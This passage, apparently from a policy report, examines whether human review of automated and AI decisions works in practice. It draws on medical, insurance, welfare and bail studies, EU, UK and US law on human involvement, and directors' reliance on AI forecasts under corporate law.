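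The "Verify" label may have failed because it appeared on every instruction, right or wrong, so the students couldn't use it to decide which ones to doubt. People taught about typical errors at least learn what to look for.

### Prompts when a doctor and an AI disagree

A warning is more useful if it appears mainly when something may be wrong. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested such a warning by randomly assigning 105 licensed physicians in China to four groups. They excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group.

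Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national medical licensing exam, five easy and five difficult. They gave their own diagnosis first and then saw a diagnosis and explanation from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. If the two diagnoses differed, they could revise theirs. Before starting, one group read that they bore full responsibility for the result, and another read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. The "dynamic" group saw reminders of responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. A control group received none of these messages.

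| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic group got about one more case in ten right than the control group, though the size of this gain is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 4 to 21 percentage points). Full responsibility made no visible difference to accuracy, but with groups this small, its true effect could range from a 9-point loss to a 10-point gain. The equal group's lower accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.07), though its members were clearly worse at judging when they were right.

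The dynamic group could have improved just by deferring to GPT-5.2, without scrutinizing its advice any better. Its members agreed with GPT-5.2 and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did, which would have raised their accuracy if GPT-5.2 was right about most of these exam cases, as seems likely. But the equal group also agreed and revised more, and its accuracy did not improve, so greater agreement is probably not the whole explanation. Liu and Wu measured accuracy, agreement and revisions, but to get a catch rate they would have to look separately at the cases in which GPT-5.2 was wrong.

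The dynamic group's confidence score also looks too good. If Liu and Wu calculated the gap between confidence and accuracy case by case, an average of 0.04 would mean that physicians were almost certain whenever they were right and had almost no confidence whenever they were wrong. They may instead have compared each physician's average confidence with their average accuracy, which would produce a small gap much more easily.

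There are other reasons for caution. Liu and Wu filed their analysis plan before collecting data but registered the study as a clinical trial only afterwards. They say they had not realized an online simulation needed registration. The full and equal groups also saw reminders worded for their own arrangements, so the wording may have affected the results as well as the timing of the dynamic group's prompts. Ten cases are too few to show whether physicians would start ignoring the prompts after a few weeks, a risk Liu and Wu acknowledge.

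The prompt works only if the physician makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which gives up much of the time the AI could save. It is triggered by disagreement, so it won't appear when the physician and the AI make the same mistake.

### Other recent experiments on reviewing AI output

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases each, along with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73% on average, against 85% for physicians whose advice had no errors. If the whole loss came from the three cases with bad advice, their scores on those cases were about 23 points lower.

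All of these physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and they were free to ignore the advice. Even this training, which was much longer than Skitka's lesson about typical errors, did not remove the problem, though the trial had no untrained group to show whether it helped. Comparing scores with and without planted errors shows how much harm the reviewers failed to prevent. This is closer to a catch rate than anything in Liu and Wu's results, but it is still indirect.

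The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either system. This result only compares override rates, but it is still informative, because professionals who were screening out discrimination should have rejected the biased system's advice more often. They may not have seen preventing discrimination as their job, since in later discussions participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

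Relying on AI may also make people worse at reviewing it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says that in his own research, systems that gave direct answers led to more reliance over time than systems that supported people's deliberation. When those answers later became wrong, people missed even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures. If he is right, an experiment with ten cases will overstate how well people review recommendations after they have seen a thousand.

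There is less evidence about AI agents, which carry out many steps and may ask for approval along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They cite research showing that experienced programmers take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and we can't tell from a description of these shortcuts how many errors they let through. A programmer who relies on good tests may catch more errors than a programmer who tries to read everything.

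Good measurements are rare across the field. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, started with 729 search results and found only 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. They excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind. Twenty of the 22 tested novices. Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven studies, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six.

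### Refusing insurance claims in seconds

Some of the best-known evidence about rushed human review comes from Cigna, an American health insurer. Its PXDX system flagged claims whose diagnosis did not match a list of accepted reasons for the treatment, and company doctors signed the refusals. According to internal spreadsheets obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, the doctors refused 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took 10 seconds to handle 50 claims at a time. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* (Becker's Payer Issues) reports that the system let doctors refuse a claim without opening the patient's file.

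Cigna replied that PXDX is simple sorting technology that matches codes and does not use AI. This matters little for the quality of the review, because a doctor can approve a list of refusals without reading it whether or not AI produced it. Cigna's better defense is that many of these refusals may be correct. If the list of accepted diagnoses is sound and a patient's diagnosis isn't on it, opening the patient's file would rarely change the decision.

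The spreadsheets record the time doctors spent and the claims they refused, but not the flagged claims they decided to pay, so they can't be used to calculate an override rate. They also don't show how many refusals were wrong, which a catch rate would require. Records of time spent can never prove that doctors scrutinized a claim, but they can sometimes rule it out. Here, 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file, so the doctors could not have caught any error that only the file would reveal.

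### Asking for a reason to disagree

According to GISWatch, Polish job centers used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. The software scored each person on 24 items, such as age, education and willingness to move, and the score determined what help they could apply for. About a third went into the lowest group, which got almost no help. Counselors could change the result, but they had to type a justification and saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change.

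Counselors changed 0.58% of results. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, who report this government figure in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, think the number was so low partly because counselors had to justify each change. They could accept a result without explanation, but a justification took time to write and the ministry could inspect it. Counselors were responsible for 234 people each on average, and 69% of interviews in 2015 lasted four minutes at most, so writing a justification could have taken up much of the available time.

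The 0.58% override rate limits the share of errors that counselors could have caught. If 5% of the results were wrong, counselors caught at most 12% of the errors (0.58 ÷ 5), even if every change they made was right. If only 0.5% were wrong, they could have caught all of them. Nobody knows the error rate, and it is hard to define the "correct" group for someone who is, for example, homeless but well qualified.

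The override rate also misses some of the counselors' influence. The software had no option for homelessness, so some counselors chose the nearest one, such as "health restrictions" or "too much competition". That choice affected the score without counting as an override or needing a written reason. Other counselors made sure homeless people ended up in the lowest group whatever their score. *Profiling the unemployed* (Niklas) reports similar variation among clerks. Many treated the computer as the final decision-maker, but some adjusted the result to suit what the unemployed person wanted.

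Hospital software also often asks doctors for a reason when they dismiss a warning about a prescription, yet doctors still dismiss these warnings often. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji, Slight and colleagues examined 157,483 warnings and found that doctors had overridden 52.6% of them. Reviewers who examined a sample of these overrides judged 53% of them appropriate. The figure was 92% for allergy warnings but only 12% for warnings about patients' kidney function.

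Unlike the Polish study, this one checked whether the overrides were right. Doctors were usually right to dismiss allergy warnings, perhaps because the patient had taken the drug safely before, but usually wrong to dismiss kidney warnings. The study doesn't give a catch rate, which would also require finding the bad warnings that doctors obeyed.

Asking reviewers for reasons only when they disagree with the system makes disagreeing more work, but doesn't help them see when they should disagree. It will tend to lower both the catch rate and the false override rate. That may be an improvement if most overrides are mistakes, as with the kidney warnings. But if the human check is meant to catch the system's errors, the requirement discourages the overrides that the check depends on.

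### Recommendations as cover for judges

In Kentucky, judges decide whether an arrested person must pay money bail to leave jail before trial. They had long been able to consult a risk score that predicts whether the person will miss court or be arrested again. In 2011, a score of 0–5 was low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk.

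*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases compared with high-risk ones. The policy also required judges to consider the risk scores, so part of the rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges already used the scores in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

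Another test covered people charged with minor offenses who had no risk factors. The judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low risk, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points once a recommendation supported leniency.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less harmful to the judge, because some of the blame goes to whoever designed it. Suppose a judge rates the harm to themselves as ten units for releasing someone who then commits misconduct, and two units for setting money bail. The judge will release anyone whose chance of misconduct is below 20% (2 ÷ 10). If following a recommendation reduces the ten units to seven, the limit rises to about 29% (2 ÷ 7). The judge then releases more people, even though their estimate of each person's risk hasn't changed.

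American judges are generally immune from damages for their rulings, so the "liability" in this argument is mostly public blame. Albright used the term "reputational cover" in a 2024 draft, while the abstract on Albright's Minneapolis Fed page refers more broadly to "the cost of certain decisions". In the data, judges' choices changed when they had little new information. They may have wanted cover, or they may simply have felt obliged to respect state policy.

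If Albright is right, a recommendation can work like an informal safe harbor, because overseers who follow it share the blame for a bad result that they would bear alone if they rejected it. In Kentucky this made judges more lenient, which was the policy's aim. A recommendation to detain someone or refuse treatment could reduce the blame for harsher decisions in the same way.

Judges did not reliably follow risk tools' recommendations, even though the recommendations gave them cover for their decisions. The Intercept (2020) reports that Megan Stevenson found releases without money bail rose by 13 percentage points after the change, but more than half of that increase was gone by 2016. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac concluded that risk tools had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia, and that judges differed greatly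 in how closely they followed them. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found similar differences: 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time.

How often judges agree with a recommendation doesn't show how often they catch errors. A judge who rejects many recommendations may be catching errors or may just be harsher than the tool, and RAND found that judges who departed from it often gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. The share of errors that judges catch would be hard to calculate even with perfect records, because nobody finds out whether a person kept in jail would have come back to court.

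## What do AI and data laws accept as real human review?

The main European and American rules on human review describe what reviewers must know, what they must look at, and whether they can change the decision. They don't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The laws also differ in what a company gains by having a reviewer. The EU's AI Act and a California law on health insurers require human review. Under European and British data protection law and California's privacy rules, involving a person can take a decision outside the restrictions on automated decisions.

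Laws that exempt decisions with human involvement from other rules reward nominal review the most. Suppose a lender handles 100,000 applications a year and pays its reviewers $40 an hour. Spending ten minutes on each application would cost about $667,000, while a five-second click on each would cost about $5,600. If human involvement exempts the lender from rules that would cost $200,000 to follow, the clicks save it money, but ten-minute reviews would cost more than following the rules. A lender with a duty to review is also tempted to do it cheaply, but nominal review doesn't exempt it from other rules.

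### Laws that make review a duty

The AI Act's rules on human oversight do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

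Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that build these systems. The European Commission's official online text, *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

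In the head scan example, Dr. Holt could have had all of these abilities and still clicked "approve" after three seconds, because Article 14 mostly covers what the system allows an overseer to do, not what the overseer does. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest aim, since even physicians with AI training did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two people who each catch half of the false matches will together catch 75% if their errors are independent, but only half if they both miss the same ones. In Skitka's flying task, pairs of students caught no more errors than students working alone.

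The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Banks and other financial firms can fulfill the monitoring duty by following their sector's rules on internal governance, but they must still assign competent overseers.

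Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. A regulator could still argue that people can't "effectively" oversee a system if they routinely miss its mistakes. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying both articles, and these could settle whether that argument works.

A company cannot avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules just by adding a reviewer. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on what the system is for, whether or not a human is involved. The Act exempts some limited tasks, such as preparing material for an assessment. Another exemption, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), covers systems that look for patterns in past decisions and are not meant to replace or influence the earlier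 human assessment "without proper human review". Human involvement can therefore help a provider show that the AI's task is minor, but no exemption applies if the system profiles people. The draft is not binding, and the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

California's law on health insurers, Senate Bill 1120, is more specific about the review itself. Since January 2025, it has barred AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional can make that decision, and they must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, the average in Cigna's spreadsheets, could not have done this. The law also covers any "algorithm, or other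 software tool" used to review care, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing, as Cigna did, that its system only matches codes.

Senate Bill 1120 also requires insurers to review their tools' performance and outcomes periodically, and to open the tools to inspection by state regulators. Of the laws discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring a check on results, but the check is on the tool. An insurer could find that its software is 95% accurate without learning whether its doctors catch any of its errors.

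### Article 22 and the reviewer who changes nothing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must provide human intervention if the person asks for it, and the person can contest the decision. Article 22 does not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the original decision.

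The word "solely" seems to give companies a reason to add a token reviewer. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidelines. Under these guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies an automated result "without any actual influence on the result" doesn't count. This nearly describes box-ticking, but the authorities didn't explain how to measure influence.

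In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case arose after a lender refused someone a loan based on information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument, reported by National Law Review, that the agency only supplied a score and the lender made the decision.

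The court's main reason was that companies could otherwise use this division of labor to get around Article 22. The court noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court took this description from the German court that referred the case. The CJEU did not examine the lender's files itself.

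*SCHUFA* lets a court consider the pattern of decisions as evidence, rather than rely on the formal presence of a second decision-maker. However, a reviewer who almost always agrees with the recommendations may still be checking them. If 1% of recommended refusals are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error will still accept 99% of the recommendations. A court that used the agreement rate alone would treat this reviewer like one who accepts everything. The mistake would do limited harm under Article 22, because it would give the applicant extra protection without making the reviewer liable for damages.

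The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the reviewers' role more directly in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, and the company said that employees in its risk team had then made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court held that Uber had not shown the employees' role to be much more than purely symbolic. Uber had not established what qualifications the employees had, or that anyone had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

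Uber lost largely because it had to provide the evidence of human involvement. It was relying on that involvement to escape a restriction, and it knew far more about its reviewers than the drivers did. Under the business judgment rule, by contrast, shareholders must show that directors were careless, so gaps in the record can protect the directors. Putting the burden of proof on the company makes a token reviewer less useful to the company, but only when somebody sues or complains.

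Article 22 may change. In March, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to a Commission proposal to stop treating the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states no longer included the change.

### Newer definitions in Britain and California

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations on whether particular kinds of involvement qualify.

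The British law also gives companies less reason to pretend that a person decided. Companies can now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them give their views, get a human to intervene and contest the result. A company might still use a token reviewer to avoid these safeguards, but it usually doesn't need one to get around a ban. Companies have more to gain from pretending when a decision is based on sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity, because the Act restricts automating these decisions much more tightly.

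California's privacy regulations define human involvement in more detail than any of these other laws. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but companies already using automated decision-making technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules for it. Those rules cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Companies must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

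The rules apply only if the technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the company uses its output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

Suppose Dr. Holt reviewed loan applications the way he reviews scans. He would know how to interpret the output and have the authority to reject it, and his employer could prove both with a training certificate and a job description. He would fail the analysis requirement, which is the hardest to prove and the only one that depends on what he does in each case. A company that relies on those documents could wrongly conclude that the rules don't apply to it.

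An earlier draft of the regulations would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by providing a key factor in it. A lender that relied heavily on a score would have been covered even if its reviewers did their job well. The California Privacy Protection Agency dropped this wording before adopting the final version, which made the quality of the human review much more important in determining whether the rules apply.

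| Law | What the reviewer must do | What the company must record | Whether anyone tests the review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Be able to understand, question and override the system | The system's automatic logs, for at least six months | No catch rate required; regulators can investigate |
| California SB 1120 | Decide medical necessity after considering the patient's history and circumstances | Policies on how it uses the tools | The insurer reviews the tool, not the doctor |
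| GDPR, Article 22 | Have actual influence on the result, according to regulators' guidelines | Nothing specific in Article 22, but the company must be able to show compliance | Courts and regulators, usually after a complaint |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Be meaningfully involved | Nothing specific about the review, but the company must be able to show compliance | Courts and regulators, usually after a complaint |
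| California privacy regulations | Understand and analyze the output, with authority to change the decision | A risk assessment, if the decision counts as automated | Regulators, if they investigate |

A company can avoid California's risk assessment for automated decisions by claiming that humans are involved. If the claim is false, the company still has less to document than one that admits its decisions are automated, unless a regulator challenges the claim.

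### Defenses for following a risk framework

Some American states have linked legal protection to how a company manages AI risk overall, not to how a person reviews each recommendation. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as unlawful discrimination. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation by means such as feedback, adversarial testing, or internal review. To rely on internal review, it must also substantially comply with a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

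To use the defense, the company must therefore have found the violation as well as adopted the framework. This is a better incentive than a defense for having the right policies, since a company that never looks for problems gets no protection. But a framework covers an organization's procedures, so complying with one is weak evidence that an individual reviewer reads the files.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have offered a similar defense to companies that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's framework. The act would also have presumed that companies had taken reasonable care if they followed the steps it listed. The statute that replaced it imposes no general duty of reasonable care, so such a presumption would serve no purpose.

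### Do these rules make flawed systems look safe?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight they require, as the experiments on automation bias suggest. It also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because officials can answer any objection by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, front-line workers get blamed instead of the people who chose the system.

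Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful about oversight, but still warn of an "illusion of human control" when overseers are responsible for preventing harm without having the means to do so. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about AI once somebody is checking it.

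Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision before they use it, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works rather than a description of the reviewer. The public could then review both the justification and the evidence. But his survey can't show that governments would have rejected flawed algorithms if no human oversight had been available to reassure people. They might have adopted the same systems and left people with nobody to appeal to.

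His criticism applies best to rules that exempt decisions involving a human. A lender that avoids Article 22 by adding a reviewer escapes restrictions that might have exposed problems with its score. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system with a human overseer must still meet separate requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, at least on paper.

The AI Act is more vulnerable to an older criticism. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly check whether an organization has a system of controls instead of examining the work itself. Organizations respond by making themselves easy to audit, and checking becomes a "ritual of verification" that reassures outsiders without telling them much. Such an auditor would find that Holt's hospital had an oversight policy, a trained radiologist and full logs, and would have no reason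 to look at the scans.

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, apply Power's argument to the AI Act. They describe the Act as process-based governance and warn that documentation may replace judgment, including in boardrooms. Their paper is a legal analysis of what the Act might encourage. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so nobody can observe how companies respond to them.

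Defenders of record-keeping can reply that enforcement is impossible without records. ProPublica could report how little time Cigna's doctors spent on refusals only because Cigna's spreadsheets showed it, and researchers know how rarely Polish counselors changed results because the government had a figure. A duty to keep records also makes it harder for a company to claim it no longer has the evidence. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act strengthen this argument. Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through the market regulator, which must request it from the company if necessary. For systems it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office can order companies to preserve data and appoint independent experts to examine the systems.

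This reply works better for some records than for others. The Cigna and Polish figures came from data on what reviewers did, whereas a note such as "Images reviewed, agree with AI" is only a claim that the review happened. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it specifically requires logs to identify the people who verified the results only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't generally require logs to show how long a reviewer looked at a case, what they opened or whether they changed the answer. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for decisions whose harm emerges slowly. A rejected job applicant who learns a year later that the software was biased may find that the company has lawfully deleted the logs, unless another law required it to keep them.

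## Can company directors rely on AI as they rely on a human expert?

A Delaware statute protects directors who rely in good faith on a competent, carefully chosen expert, even when the expert is wrong. It is less clear whether this protection extends to reliance on AI. In *Ownership and Trust*, Langenbucher (2025) imagines a bank whose directors are deciding whether to close branches. An AI system predicts that 85% of affected customers will switch to online banking, so the directors close the branches, but only half switch and the rest move to other banks. The directors would have a familiar defense if a consultant had made the forecast, but because an AI made it, they must first show that the statute covers AI.

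### Does an AI's output count?

An AI system is not one of the officers, employees or board committees listed in section 141(e) of the Delaware Code. It is probably not an outside expert either, because the statute calls such an expert a "person". Section 141 also requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. "Person" on its own therefore presumably includes organizations such as investment banks, but current law doesn't treat software as a person of any kind.

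Section 141(e) also protects reliance on a company's records, so the bank's directors could argue that the forecast became a record when somebody saved it. That would be a very broad reading of "record", because it would let directors avoid the conditions on outside experts just by filing the expert's report. The bank's directors could also argue that they relied on the model's developer, a company and therefore a legal person. That argument is reasonable if the developer's staff ran the model and presented the results, but weak if they only sold the bank a subscription.

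California's *Corporations Code section 309* has a similar list, but covers information that the listed people "prepared or presented". Directors must also make reasonable inquiries when the circumstances call for it, and lose the protection if they know something that makes their reliance unwarranted.

In both states, directors have the best claim to protection when an officer gives them the AI's output. If the chief financial officer shows them an AI forecast, the officer has "presented" it, regardless of what produced it. California also requires directors to believe that the officer is reliable and competent in the matter. Delaware has no such condition for officers and employees, so its directors may face fewer conditions when an employee gives them an AI forecast than when they hire an expert. Read literally, Delaware's statute protects them even if the employee only pasted the forecast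 into a slide.

*Van Gorkom* suggests that courts would not read the statute so literally. In that case, the chairman's talk about a merger agreement he had not read did not count as a report. A financial officer who presents a forecast without knowing whether anyone has tested the model is in a similar position.

Australian law has a stricter version of the same protection. It presumes that a director's reliance was reasonable only if the director made "an independent assessment" of the information. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, notes in his lecture *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the expert must be a person. He thinks directors may also need grounds to believe that this person is competent in using AI as well as in the subject. He asks whether, if a manager simply hands a delegated task to an AI, the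 board has in substance delegated it to the AI, which Australian law doesn't allow.

Bell suggests that boards require managers to say whether they used AI for a report, how they obtained its output and how they verified it. The bank's directors would then at least know whether their financial officer had checked the forecast or only passed it on.

### Checking advice from a model nobody can fully inspect

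Germany's highest civil court has gone further than Delaware's courts in requiring directors to check expert advice. In *ISION* (2011), a company's management board had raised capital by a method that the courts later held illegal. A member of the supervisory board, which monitors management, had suggested the method, and his law firm was working on the deal. The managers said they had relied on him and his firm in good faith.

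The court rejected this defense. In Langenbucher's summary, the managers bore the risk of misunderstanding the law even though they were not lawyers, and each had to make sure the expert's opinion was "plausible". She takes this to mean comparing the advice with their own market knowledge, experience and possibly intuition. *ISION* concerned legal advice from people, but she expects German judges to require the same check on an expert's predictions.

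Directors can check a human expert's opinion by asking for the reasons behind it. Langenbucher's *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (2024) argues that this works badly with AI. In her example, a board wants to know what price investors will pay when the company first sells shares to the public. An AI might find that the chief executive's looks, or the number of coffee shops around the stock exchange, help to predict the price. A human analyst would have to explain why coffee shops matter, and the directors could judge the explanation. The AI has only found a correlation, and if the model is opaque, the directors wouldn't even know that coffee shops affected its answer. Seeing the model's variables would help only somewhat, because they may all look sensible while the mistake is in the data.

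Directors can still compare a forecast with their own experience, but this check is more useful for deciding which forecasts to investigate than which to reject. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 forecasts and gets 100 wrong. Experienced directors find half of the wrong forecasts odd, and also a tenth of the 900 correct ones. If they reject every odd forecast, they miss 50 mistakes and throw out 90 correct forecasts, which makes 140 errors, compared with 100 if they had accepted everything. If they instead investigate the 140 odd forecasts and always find the right answer, only the 50 mistakes that didn't look odd remain.

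Directors can also test a model without seeing inside it. The bank's board could ask how well the model predicted past branch closures that were not in its training data, whether a simpler statistical method gives a similar answer, and whether the forecast changes sensibly when the inputs change. It could also ask where the data came from, since Langenbucher points out that a model trained on one bank's customers in one region may not work elsewhere. An AI is easier to test than a consultant because staff can run it on hundreds of past closures. But good results on past closures don't guarantee accurate forecasts when customers' habits change.

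### Should directors be allowed to use opaque models?

Some German scholars think that a board which uses an opaque model gives up its authority to an oracle. Langenbucher disagrees, because directors don't know exactly how a search engine or a GPS device produces its results either, and nobody thinks these tools make the decision. In her view, a board gives up its authority only if it commits itself to following the AI whatever it recommends, and whether the model is explainable makes no difference.

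She compares an AI's prediction to the other uncertainties directors face, such as how competitors will react. Her example is a drug company deciding whether to invest in research based on protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system. The directors need to know how reliable the predictions are and what it would cost to check them. Suppose the research costs $20 million, and there is a 30% chance that the structure is wrong and the money is wasted. A $500,000 laboratory test that would reveal the mistake saves $6 million on average, so it is worth doing. The directors can work this out without knowing how AlphaFold reached its answer.

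However, directors can't treat breaking the law as another business risk. Langenbucher imagines a lender that uses an opaque model to decide who gets credit. Its programmers have programmed the model to ignore gender, but it may infer gender from first names. Whether the lender may use the model depends on how courts interpret discrimination law. Some courts might require only that the model never receive the customer's gender as an input, while others might prohibit opaque models for credit decisions.

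She combines these ideas in a scheme with two dimensions. Courts should review a decision more closely when the law gives directors less discretion, and when directors rely more heavily on outside help. The table shows how closely courts would review each kind of decision.

| Kind of decision | Directors mostly use their own judgment | Directors lean heavily on the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business judgment | Least closely (the drug company's research) | More closely (a strategy based mainly on an AI's prediction) |
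| Compliance with the law | More closely (a lender whose explainable model uses a short list of known data) | Most closely (a lender whose opaque model decides who gets credit) |

AlphaFold is a favorable example because a laboratory can test a protein structure before the company spends much on it. The bank can't fully test its forecast without closing some branches, although it could start with a few. Langenbucher's argument for opaque models is strongest when a test is cheap and a mistake is easy to reverse.

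The scheme also gives directors a reason to hide how much they relied on AI. If heavy reliance brings closer review, they will want their minutes to describe the forecast as one consideration among many. A judge would struggle to tell whether that was true.

This scheme is harder to justify if the AI forecasts better than the directors, because a court would still look more closely at directors who followed a well-tested model than at directors who followed their instincts. Langenbucher accepts that the AI may be more capable, but replies that shareholders did not elect it. That is a good reason to keep directors responsible, but a weaker reason to trust their instincts over a tested forecast, because shareholders presumably also want the directors they elect to use the best information available.

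### Could directors be obliged to use AI?

Directors lose the protection of the business judgment rule if they fail to inform themselves. Helleringer and Möslein (2025) argue in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* that as AI becomes cheaper and more accurate, decisions made without it may no longer count as reasonably informed. They call this expected duty to use AI the "AI judgment rule". Courts might also expect directors to use AI to correct their own biases, such as looking for evidence that supports what they already believe.

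They acknowledge several limits to their argument. Directors may weigh the cost of more information against its benefits. AI is most useful when there is plenty of relevant data from a stable environment, and much less useful in an unprecedented geopolitical crisis. Even for hiring executives, research they cite left 70% of the variation in performance unexplained. They also cite experiments suggesting that people are poor at combining an AI's advice with their own reasoning and tend to rely completely on the advice, especially when the question involves many numbers.

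That tendency is a serious problem for a duty to use AI. If people mostly accept AI recommendations, requiring directors to consult AI may produce more forecasts but no more scrutiny. Something similar happened after *Van Gorkom*, when boards began to buy fairness opinions to protect themselves. An AI analysis would be much cheaper than a fairness opinion, so boards could adopt the habit faster.

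Bell is also wary of such a duty. He thinks it may be too prescriptive to require boards to consult every source that AI could search, since they often have to decide quickly. In his view, they should ask whether they have enough reliable information to make an informed decision. A Delaware plaintiff would also have to show that failing to use AI was gross negligence. It seems unlikely to qualify while many competent boards still make similar decisions without AI.

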